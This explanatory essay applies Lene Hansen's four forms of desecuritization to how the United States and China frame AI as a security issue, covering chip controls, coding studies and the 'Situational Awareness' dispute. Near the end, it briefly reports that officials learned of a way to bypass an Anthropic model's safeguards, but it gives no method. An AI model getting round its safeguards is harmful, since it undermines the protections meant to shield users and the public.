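# Hansen's four forms of desecuritization applied to AI risk

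## Securitization, desecuritization and Hansen's four forms

Securitization is the process in which a speaker presents something as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics to stop it. Desecuritization is the reverse, in which an issue leaves emergency mode and returns to ordinary political bargaining. Both terms come from the Copenhagen School, the scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition, noticed that researchers were using "desecuritization" for very different things. Her *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) sorts those uses into four forms: change through stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing. The article appeared online in November 2011, but later writers usually date it 2012.

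Hansen wrote about the Cold War, national minorities and former soldiers, not AI. But governments, companies and experts have changed how they talk about AI danger since 2023, and her forms can help distinguish cases where somebody has dealt with the danger from cases where they have only stopped mentioning it. Sorting AI cases by her forms is a new use of them, and the judgements about which form fits each case are not hers.

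### What makes a securitization

In the 1980s many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security, which had chiefly meant the military defence of the state, to include the environment, welfare and migration. In his 1995 book chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that they had accepted too much of the old idea. They assumed that security exists before anyone speaks of it, and that more of it is always better. But the word keeps its older associations, so a politician who calls pollution a security problem suggests a threat, a defence against it and a state that runs the defence. This picture may fit pollution poorly, because polluters seldom intend the harm, some of them live inside the country, and central command is often an inefficient way to change what they do.

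Wæver therefore studied what people do when they use the word "security", leaving aside whether a country is in fact secure. He took from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship, instead of describing something. Wæver argued that when a state's representative uses the word "security" about a development, that person moves it into a special area and claims a right to use any means needed to block it. Later work in the Copenhagen School made clear that the word itself need not occur. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text, gives the example of the migrant camp in Calais that people called "the Jungle", a name that presents the camp as lawless and dangerous.

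A security claim differs from other kinds of alarm because it is about survival. In Wæver's account, a security problem can undercut the political order of a state and so change the terms of every other question. Schools and pensions have to wait, because a state that loses the contest will no longer decide about them. Wæver took this logic from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as a test of will in which each side has reason to use everything it has. Leaders can present an economic or ideological challenge as the same kind of test, even when no soldiers are involved.

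Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a fuller theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out its parts. The speaker, or securitizing actor, is usually someone with authority, such as a minister or a member of the military or economic elite. The speaker names a threat to a referent object, which is something said to have a right to survive and to need protection. This is often the state, but it can be an industry, a nation's identity, a religious community, a species or the planet's climate. An audience, which may be the whole public or only a circle of other officials, has to accept the claim. In doing so, it also accepts emergency measures that break the rules binding everyone in ordinary times. Emergency politics means making decisions through secrecy, haste or exceptional powers and justifying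 this by a threat to survival.

Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization for securitizations on a scale above the single state. The Cold War is the standard case. A claim that something endangers all of humanity would also count.

According to the 1998 book, issues must be "staged as existential threats to a referent object" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). A threat staged in this sense can be real, but someone still has to present it as a matter of survival before emergency measures follow. The size of a danger does not determine whether it is securitized. Critical Legal Thinking points out that many more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks, but since September 2001 governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify mass surveillance, war and the suspension of civil rights. Hansen,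 following Wæver, holds that the decision to securitize or desecuritize cannot be derived from the objective status of a threat. It is a political choice, and those who make it are responsible for it. A person can therefore want to take an issue out of emergency politics without believing that the danger is small.

The audience became important only as the theory developed. In 1995 Wæver still wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) describes how the 1998 book shifted the emphasis. A speaker's claim was now only a "securitizing move", which became a securitization if the audience consented. The distinction matters in practice because many moves fail, and failure hurts the speaker, whom Wæver compares to a gambler raising the bet. For decades the communist rulers of Eastern Europe could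 call any unwelcome change a security matter and suppress it. This stopped working in 1989 because, in Wæver's reading, nobody in the elite was still willing to take the central position from which to make such claims.

McDonald objects more generally that the theory covers mainly what dominant people say at one decisive moment. It therefore leaves out threats that build up slowly through images and bureaucratic routine, as well as people whom nobody has authorized to speak for the community.

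### From depoliticized to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place issues on a scale from depoliticized (they write "non-politicized") through politicized to securitized. Depoliticized issues are those that no government deals with and nobody debates in public, or that technicians handle as routine. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on them, and citizens can dispute the decisions. Hansen adds that an issue becomes politicized only if somebody claims that it is significant for society and somebody opens it to argument. Leaders treat securitized issues as a special kind of politics or as above politics.

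Debate stops at both ends of the scale, at one because the issue seems too technical or too minor and at the other because it seems too urgent. Hansen notes that technical management, like securitization, takes contestable decisions out of political bargaining. It therefore matters where an issue lands when it leaves emergency mode. The 1998 definition describes desecuritization as a return to normal bargaining, and Hansen suggests that it might be best to keep the word for moves that end in the middle of the scale. Her own fourth form, silencing, moves an issue to the depoliticized end. She includes it because researchers were already using "desecuritization" in this sense, but remarks that it stretches the theory the most of the four forms.

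The scale may not fit every country. Nicole Jackson, whom Hansen cites, found it hard to apply to authoritarian states because they have no normal politics for an issue to return to. Bourbeau and Vuori nevertheless apply it to China in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*. They describe how Mao Zedong presented Soviet "revisionism" as a matter of life and death for the Communist Party, and how Beijing moved its relations with Moscow back to negotiation from the early 1980s on. In a case like that, the normal politics to which the issue returns is mostly bargaining between governments, and open debate among citizens may not come with it.

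### Why nobody can simply declare the threat over

Hansen explains why words cannot directly take an issue out of emergency mode, even if words can put it there. A leader who announces "this is no longer a threat" is still using the language of security, and invites everyone to check whether the announcement is true.

Wæver had already distinguished three situations where most people see two. In security there is a threat and a response to it, and in insecurity there is a threat and no response. People in both situations organize their thinking around the threat. Only in the third does the question of security not arise, and people in that situation do not call it security. Desecuritizing an issue therefore means no longer talking about it in terms of security.

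In Hansen's view, parties become less threatening to each other in the course of treating each other as less threatening. They don't first agree that a danger has passed and then agree to stop speaking of it as one. Much of this happens through speech, but it takes many speech acts, and none of them desecuritizes by itself.

Bourbeau and Vuori summarize the routes to desecuritization that Wæver listed in later work: not talking about the issue in security terms, keeping responses in forms that do not create a security dilemma, and moving the issue into normal politics. A security dilemma arises when one state takes steps to protect itself, others cannot tell whether the purpose is defence or attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe. An issue can also stop being treated as a security matter without anyone planning it, because someone solves the original problem, the audience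 loses interest, or the thing that needed protection ceases to exist.

Scholars disagree about how far desecuritization can be deliberate. Andreas Behnke holds that issues can only fade away, because any explicit discussion of whether something is still a security issue keeps open the possibility that it is. Bourbeau and Vuori reply that empirical studies show politicians making active moves to desecuritize, though they concede that a definite end point is hard to name.

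Milder language is weak evidence that an issue has been desecuritized. In Hansen's example, a politician may avoid calling immigrants a threat and say instead that they would be "better helped in their own environments", while border institutions go on working as they would against an enemy. She suggests that speakers choose such phrases because they expect less resistance to them.

Securitizations are hardest to undo once they are built into institutions. At first, a leader has to argue for emergency measures. After some years, agencies and procedures exist, and officials follow them without anyone restating the threat, so opponents have no speech to answer. Hansen notes that such arrangements may rest on repression, or on an audience that consented so many times that its consent became routine. The audience might in principle withdraw its consent, but emergency powers include a right to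 keep information from the public, and people cannot campaign against a practice they have never heard of. The best opening comes when someone brings the practice to public attention, because the politicians formally responsible for it then have to choose between lending it their legitimacy and cutting it back.

No exit is final. An issue that has left emergency mode can return to it, and this return is called resecuritization.

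### How Hansen reached the four forms

By 2011 there were two largely separate bodies of writing about desecuritization. Political theorists argued over what kind of politics the Copenhagen School had in mind. Some, including Jef Huysmans, thought its preference for desecuritization was only technical and managerial. Other researchers applied the term to cases, and their results did not fit together. A study of Turkey used it when one set of enemies replaced another. A study of Mikhail Gorbachev's Arctic policy used it for issues that returned to normal politics with no new threat in their place. A study of Sierra Leone after its civil war used it for what happened to women who had fought and then missed out on the funding that male ex-fighters received.

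Hansen read the two literatures together and argued that the theory had a rich idea of politics after all. Securitization only makes sense in contrast to the normal politics it suspends, so leaving emergency mode is as political a decision as entering it. The idea of desecuritization also had a political origin. Wæver developed it during détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs, while looking for ways East European dissidents could change their societies without provoking a security response from their rulers.

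From this reading she took two things to look for in each case study: what happens to the distinction between friend and enemy, and what happens to public debate. Both reflect an old disagreement about politics. The German jurist Carl Schmitt held that a political community cannot exist without telling friends from enemies. The political theorist Hannah Arendt saw politics as equals coming together to debate and build a common world, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas put his hope in discussion in which the better argument can win. Someone who agrees with Schmitt will expect a new enemy whenever an old one disappears, while someone closer to Arendt or Habermas can imagine enemies who stop being enemies. Hansen shows that the Copenhagen School takes its idea of security from Schmitt but not its idea of politics, so the theory allows either outcome.

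Each form can be used on three levels: as a view of what politics is and could become, as a description of how a particular case unfolds, and as a source of moral and political questions about that case. Hansen says that evidence cannot test the forms as views of politics, and she does not try to decide which view is right. An observer can also describe a case with one form while holding the view of politics behind another. For example, an observer may describe the end of a border dispute as rearticulation, because the parties found a solution, and still believe that the two countries will sooner or later need new enemies.

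Hansen calls the forms ideal types, meaning simplified pure cases, and says that the analysis of a single real case may combine two or more of them. Because she drew the forms from the existing debates and studies, she thought it unlikely, at least at the time, that anyone would find a desecuritization that could not be analysed using the four. She left it to further work to find cases that blur the types or call for new ones. Bourbeau and Vuori have since proposed adding pre-emptive desecuritization through rebuttal, in which someone openly contests a claim of threat before it becomes policy.

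### The four forms

Change through stabilization is a slow move out of security talk. The rivals recognize each other as legitimate and stop treating each dispute as a matter of survival, while the larger conflict stays in the background. They can then deal with each other, which opens some room for ordinary politics on both sides. Hansen took this form from Wæver's account of détente. Her main worry is that it is conservative, since stabilizing a relationship with a bad regime also helps to stabilize the regime.

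In replacement, one issue leaves the security agenda as another enters it. People still divide the world into friends and enemies, and emergency politics continues, directed at the new issue. Followers of Schmitt think this must always happen, whereas most other scholars would grant only that it sometimes does. Hansen would ask whether the new threat differs in kind from the old one or whether one state or group has merely taken the place of another.

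Rearticulation means that an issue leaves the security agenda because a political solution addresses the threat or grievance behind it. No larger conflict remains in the background, and the issue moves into open politics. In the most complete version, the parties also change how they see themselves and each other. Hansen cautions that conflicts that looked settled have returned before, and that a supposed solution may have left the basic grievance unaddressed, which would make it closer to silencing.

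Silencing occurs when an issue or a group drops out of security talk without being answered or openly debated. This shrinks the public sphere, because people who may still be in danger no longer appear in it. Hansen applies the term only when there was some earlier connection to securitization, since it would be useless if it covered everything that nobody ever called a threat.

### One dam, four endings

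Suppose two states share a river and the upstream state starts to build a large dam. The downstream president tells parliament that the neighbour will soon be able to starve the nation by cutting off its water. Parliament agrees, sends troops to the border, makes the river's flow figures a state secret and lets the government jail anyone who publishes them. The upstream government replies that it will treat any interference with the dam as an attack on its sovereignty. On the downstream side, the president is the speaker, the dam is the threat, the nation is the referent object, parliament is the audience, and the troops and the secrecy law are the emergency measures.

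Under change through stabilization, the two governments may still disagree about who owns the water, but each has accepted that the other has a lawful interest in the river. Engineers from both sides meet every month, exchange figures and give notice before they move the gates. The troops have gone home, newspapers may print the figures, and ministers complain about the volume of water. A bad drought or a new president could bring the soldiers back, and the farmers who wanted the dam gone have noticed that their own government now takes it for granted.

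In replacement, a new security threat takes the place of the old one. Suppose fighting breaks out on the downstream state's eastern frontier, and the president stops talking about the dam and starts talking about infiltrators from the east. Parliament moves the troops there and rewrites the secrecy law to cover their positions. The water ministry takes over the river file, and its officials argue with their upstream colleagues as routinely as they argue about fishing quotas. The river is now a matter of normal politics, while the eastern frontier is treated as a security threat.

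It is rearticulation if the two states have signed a treaty that guarantees a minimum flow in dry months, gives the downstream state a share of the electricity and a seat on the board that controls the gates, and sends disputes to a court both accept. The downstream public argued over the text for a year and approved it in a referendum. The neighbour can no longer starve the nation, because it does not control the gates alone. People still quarrel, mainly about the price of electricity.

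Under silencing, there is no treaty or commission. The reservoir behind the dam has filled. A new president does not mention the dam, the flow figures go to a technical office that publishes nothing, and journalists have lost interest. Near the river's mouth, salt water has entered the wells of fishing villages that used to be mentioned in every speech about the nation's survival. The villagers' complaints go to a district engineer, who has no authority over the river.

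Counting how often the president said "threat" would not be enough to tell these endings apart, because in each of them the speeches no longer mention the dam. The endings can also occur together. A treaty that guarantees water to the large farms but leaves out the fishing villages is rearticulation for the farmers and silencing for the villagers.

China's dams on shared rivers are a real counterpart to the invented dam. Bourbeau and Vuori, drawing on Biba's 2013 study of the Mekong, the Brahmaputra, the Irtysh and the Ili, describe how China has responded to its neighbours' worries with reassuring language, more transparency and intermittent cooperation, to keep the dams from becoming a security issue. They class this as pre-emptive desecuritization and group it with change through stabilization, among the moves that start from a situation outside security. Hansen instead describes stabilization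 as a slow way out of an existing security discourse. A long rivalry can contain both, if some of its disputes have reached emergency mode and others have not.

### A test for other cases

Hansen defines the four forms but doesn't provide a test for them. The four questions below are a test based on her definitions. It applies only to an issue that people once treated as a matter of survival, and only where both the emergency measures and the talk of survival have receded.

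1. Is the underlying conflict still there?
2. Has another threat taken its place on the security agenda?
3. Has anyone answered the grievance behind the original claim?
4. Do people still debate the matter openly, and who has dropped out of the debate?

| Form | Conflict still there? | New threat in its place? | Grievance answered? | Open debate, and who has dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilization | Yes, but both sides manage it | Not necessarily | No, or only in part | Some debate, in ordinary terms; those who wanted deeper change may have lost support |
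| Replacement | Possibly | Yes | Not necessarily | Attention has moved to the new threat, where emergency rules may limit debate |
| Rearticulation | No | No | Yes | Yes; nobody with a serious stake is missing |
| Silencing | Often | Not necessarily | No | Little or none; those still at risk have dropped out |

The grievance question is the hardest to answer from official statements, because a government will say the matter is closed whether it has settled the issue or silenced it. Later statements from the people who first raised the alarm are better evidence, if someone still asks them. When the answers point to two forms at once, it helps to ask the questions again for each group, as with the farmers and the villagers on the river.

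## How AI became a security issue in the United States and China

Applying the four questions to AI requires knowing who has treated it as a matter of survival and why. Some speakers say that a rival country's AI threatens the nation, and others say that AI itself threatens humanity. The first group usually wants its own country to build AI faster and keep the technology from the rival, while the second wants to slow AI down or bring it under shared control. Since 2022 the United States has responded to the first claim with exceptional measures against China's AI industry, but governments have responded to the second mostly with declarations, research institutes and reporting rules.

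### A rival's AI as a threat to the nation

In the United States, the claim that AI was a security issue took official form in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's final report of 2021, quoted in Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, described AI as "the most powerful tool in generations". The commissioners wanted to protect the nation, and above all its military and technological lead over China. They addressed a small audience of Congress, the president and defence officials, who could approve funding and write rules. They asked for much more spending on military AI and for export controls that would help keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

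Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, brought the claim to a wider audience in June 2024 with his essay "Situational Awareness". He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He expected the government to take over its development in a programme he called "the Project", with security tight enough to keep the models from Chinese spies. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

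### AI as a threat to humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to develop modern AI. The statement's referent object is humanity. Its audience is harder to identify because no body can accept such a claim on humanity's behalf. The signatories, who proposed no particular measure, were therefore addressing governments and the public everywhere.

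In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No pause followed. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued statements in Oxford in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposed joint research and an international governance regime.

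By the Copenhagen School's standard, these were securitizing moves that drew attention but led to few exceptional measures. In the United States, the closest to an exceptional measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that such requirements are standard in the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, where nobody has to invoke survival to justify them. They think a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first.

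If a government later stops talking about extinction, it may only be dropping a claim that it never fully accepted. Hansen's silencing presupposes that an issue was securitized earlier, and the extinction claim was securitized much less fully than the claim about China.

The same people sometimes warn of both a race between states and the dangers of AI itself. Schmidt wrote a book on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to Perry World House's critical essay *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the three predict that states will rush to be first with AGI and face "a security dilemma of existential nature". They also hold that AI, if unmanaged, endangers its creators as much as anyone. The essay calls this account contradictory, but a government could believe both claims and race to build a technology it fears.

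### Threat and risk in 25 American texts

The most detailed study of this language in the United States is by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells of the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, the research organization that funded it. They collected 25 speech acts from government bodies, scientific organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization", "regulation" and "adversary", taking some from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

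Research on climate policy distinguishes threat language from risk language. A speaker using threat language describes direct harm to something valued, often from an identifiable opponent, to justify secrecy and exceptional action. A speaker using risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. An official who warns that China will use AI to design a weapon is using threat language, while one who warns that widely available models could make weapons easier to design is using risk language. In normal politics, by contrast, speakers weigh safety against other goods and look for a compromise.

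"Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and 1.60% in Biden's executive order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The commission's report mentions China 696 times, and "adversary" accounts for 5.5% of its codings. The most frequent code in the executive order was "risk", at 42.24%. The share for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress.

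The pattern also appears across the whole corpus. "Risk" was coded about three times as often as "threat" (1,135 times against 383). But "regulation" appeared with "risk" more than nine times as often as with "threat" (66 against 7), and "militarization" about two and a half times as often (27 against 11). So these speakers seldom talked about a threat when they discussed regulation, and they talked about one somewhat more often than the overall proportions would predict when they discussed military uses.

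Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain the split between threat and risk language mainly by institution: defence and security bodies use threat language, while the White House and civilian departments tend to use risk language. They also consider whether the split follows the party in power, since most of the threat-oriented documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk language was more common under Biden. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI also leans towards risk language. Two texts contained no security language, including a September 2024 speech on AI and development by Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken.

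Scientists and independent experts usually described humanity as the thing in danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the scientists' dialogues as macrosecuritization in risk language and the 2023 extinction statement as macrosecuritization in threat language. The second classification is debatable, since the signatories wrote of "risk" and named neither an opponent nor a specific measure. Most of the statement's alarm comes from its comparison with nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's essay is an example of national securitization, with the "free world" as the referent object and China as the threat. Even articles that dismiss talk of extinction as fiction tend to present humanity as what AI could harm.

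These results come from a small and selective corpus. For the government texts, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, risks or emerging threats, so the study cannot show how common security language is in American politics as a whole. The central comparison is between one advisory report and one executive order, which differ in author, purpose, date and administration. Any of those differences could explain the gap. The article lists the commission's interim report of November 2019 as the text coded, but 696 mentions of China is a lot for that fairly short document, and the count may come from the final report of 2021, which is more than 700 pages long. Word counts also do not measure whether an audience accepted what speakers said. The corpus ends in 2024, so it misses the second Trump administration, including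 the renaming of the government's AI safety institute and the measures of 2026.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend moving from threat language to risk language and eventually to ordinary politics. They concede that risk language can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage people to police themselves. In Wæver's terms, risk language is still security language, so moving from threat to risk would be at most a first step toward desecuritization.

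### Why the nation tends to win over humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto about why states fail to protect humanity as a whole. He called this problem "macrosecuritization failure", in which someone with standing to speak presents an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to remove the danger. Sears died in March 2023, soon after completing the dissertation. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the abstracts of his work.

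Sears argued that because no world authority can speak or act for humanity, the great powers decide what happens. Within each power, the story that humanity is in danger and the powers must restrain themselves together competes with the story that the nation is in danger and must stay ahead. He held that the outcome depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what political leaders believe about the threat. If these conditions favour the national story, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger, and the powers compete even when competing makes that danger worse.

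Sears tested this account on the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and on AI since 2014. The atomic case fits best. In 1946 the United States proposed international control at the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and an arms race followed. The convention banned a class of weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing it. The AI case had not ended when he wrote. Three cases with such different outcomes can make his account plausible, but they cannot establish that the national security narrative caused the failures to cooperate, because deep rivalry may produce both.

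Buzan and Wæver offer a reason why the national story has an advantage. Members of a state or civilization can usually define themselves against outsiders, but humanity has no human outsiders. This is Schmitt's friend–enemy distinction again, and it suggests that appeals to humanity start at a disadvantage whoever makes them.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears but are less pessimistic. They argue that national security measures can protect everyone when the danger is shared. If a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons requires safeguards in its own companies' models, people in other countries also become safer. Even measures against a rival can help. When the United States makes companies guard their model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model) to stop China copying them, it also protects the weights from terrorists. They cite the precedent of states giving up their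 biological weapons programmes out of national interest before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. But they warn that if one country seemed close to a transformative AI system, its rivals might bomb its data centres to stop it from gaining a permanent advantage. They think the outcome depends less on whether speakers appeal to the nation or to humanity than on which threat they describe and which measures they take.

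Other scholars identify different obstacles. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, and links this to the way such claims ask people to think of humanity's time as finite. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that nuclear states resist disarmament partly because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. If that is right, better arguments about the common danger would not be enough. Success might also be undesirable, since it could bring emergency powers, even if they were used on humanity's behalf. Sears proposed "existential security", a security policy centred on humanity's survival, and *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) asks whether it would safeguard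 humanity or globalize power.

### The dispute over "Situational Awareness"

Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, a critic concerned with AI safety used Sears's thesis against it. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. On this reading, Aschenbrenner was helping to start the race by telling influential readers that it was inevitable.

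Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a lead of one or two years over China so that American developers would have time to slow down at the critical moment and make the technology safe. The critic's most important argument for desecuritization is that a government can build such a lead only by convincing itself that the nation's survival depends on it, and would then have to drop this belief to use the lead for safety. History gives little reason to expect a government to do so. The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The critic added that if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Aschenbrenner claimed, the other nuclear powers would have a reason to attack before it was ready.

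Readers disagreed about how much this proved. Some accepted many of the essay's forecasts but shared the critic's dislike of its tone of inevitability. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had not seriously considered cooperation with China, but said this did not make cooperation the right policy, and still thought Aschenbrenner more likely to be correct. Another defended him, saying he really believed that the technical problem of making AI safe could be solved in months with a sufficient lead. Much of the dispute depends on that belief. Someone who holds it will see China as the larger danger and value a lead, but a two-year lead is of little use to someone who thinks the problem may take decades.

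One reader also objected that, with Trump likely to win the 2024 election, few politicians would listen to warnings about threats to humanity, and national security officials might be the only people able to persuade Republicans to act. The critic answered that national securitization still had a poor record, even if the alternative looked unlikely, and that laboratory security or limits on sharing model weights could go through normal politics.

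The critic had also argued that national securitization is dangerous by definition, because Sears's term "macrosecuritization failure" already includes the failure to remove the threat. Readers objected that a definition cannot establish facts about the world. The critic admitted that the wording was poor and the definition slippery, and could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively. This weakens Sears's thesis as a guide to policy, since states might control a danger to humanity without first being persuaded to treat it as one.

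### China's two claims

In China, the central government made the first influential claims about AI and security. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries were using it to strengthen their national security. It also warned that AI could affect social stability, employment and privacy, and asked for development that was "safe, reliable and controllable".

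In his 2021 article *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government was presenting AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. He traced the appeal of this language to old Chinese anxieties about technological backwardness and the Communist Party's concern for the security of its rule, both heightened by great-power rivalry. He also thought the strategy could backfire, because security talk that persuades people at home may get in the way of Beijing's other aims for AI.

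Zeng's account also helps with a difficulty in applying the theory to an authoritarian state, where the public cannot easily refuse its consent. The audience that matters here is those whose cooperation the central government needs, such as provincial officials who control budgets and companies that decide what to build. They can respond slowly or half-heartedly, so the government has reason to persuade them.

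American chip controls have since made the United States the specific opponent in China's security claim. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that China must master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software, and build an AI system it can control without relying on others. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, over alleged security risks in a chip it had designed for Chinese customers. By then China had also imposed export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials that chipmakers need. Both governments now present dependence on the other's supply chain as a danger to the nation.

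Chinese officials have also increasingly described AI itself as dangerous. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity and calls for AI to stay under human control, a phrase repeated in China's account of the November 2026 summit with the United States. But it also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, which is a complaint about Washington. In his 2025 remarks to the Politburo, Xi spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. These are mostly statements about risk, and the nearest Chinese equivalent to the 2023 extinction statement comes from scientists such as Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, who signed statements of the international dialogues.

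Much Chinese AI regulation protects the political order. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to keep the output of generative AI services in line with the party's "core socialist values", and to put services that could shape public opinion through a security assessment. Officials now handle these requirements as a registration procedure. Few people debate them openly, so they are closer to the depoliticized end of the scale than to normal politics.

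### Chip controls, from exception to routine

The longest-lasting American measures are the controls on advanced chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of chips used to train AI and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes what followed as a steady expansion "in fits and starts". In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered certain model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

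In August 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 for a 25% share. Allowing sales in return for a share of the revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that they endanger the nation's survival. For a time, part of the chip dispute looked like ordinary trade politics, although the underlying export controls stayed in place.

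In November 2026 the administration tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in third countries. A new rule, in force since November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US regulators use for chips, or about 2,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from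 these added requirements.

The November 2026 tightening combines both kinds of politics. The rule's text is public, lawyers can dispute its definitions, and companies have 60 days to comment, but it took effect before anyone could do so. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

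Hansen's remarks on institutions apply to the controls, which have become routine but remain on the security agenda. Four years after the first controls, licensing officers, compliance departments and law firms work with them every day, and nobody has to argue again that Chinese AI threatens the nation.

### The June 2026 order against two models

The clearest case of emergency politics came from the same bureau. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which developers would show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. The law firm Paul Weiss noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify would be classified and might never become public. Heath (2026) objected in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.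 A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, which the company had offered only to a restricted group because of its hacking abilities.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone within hours. Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called the practical effect "a global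 kill switch". ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the directive as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

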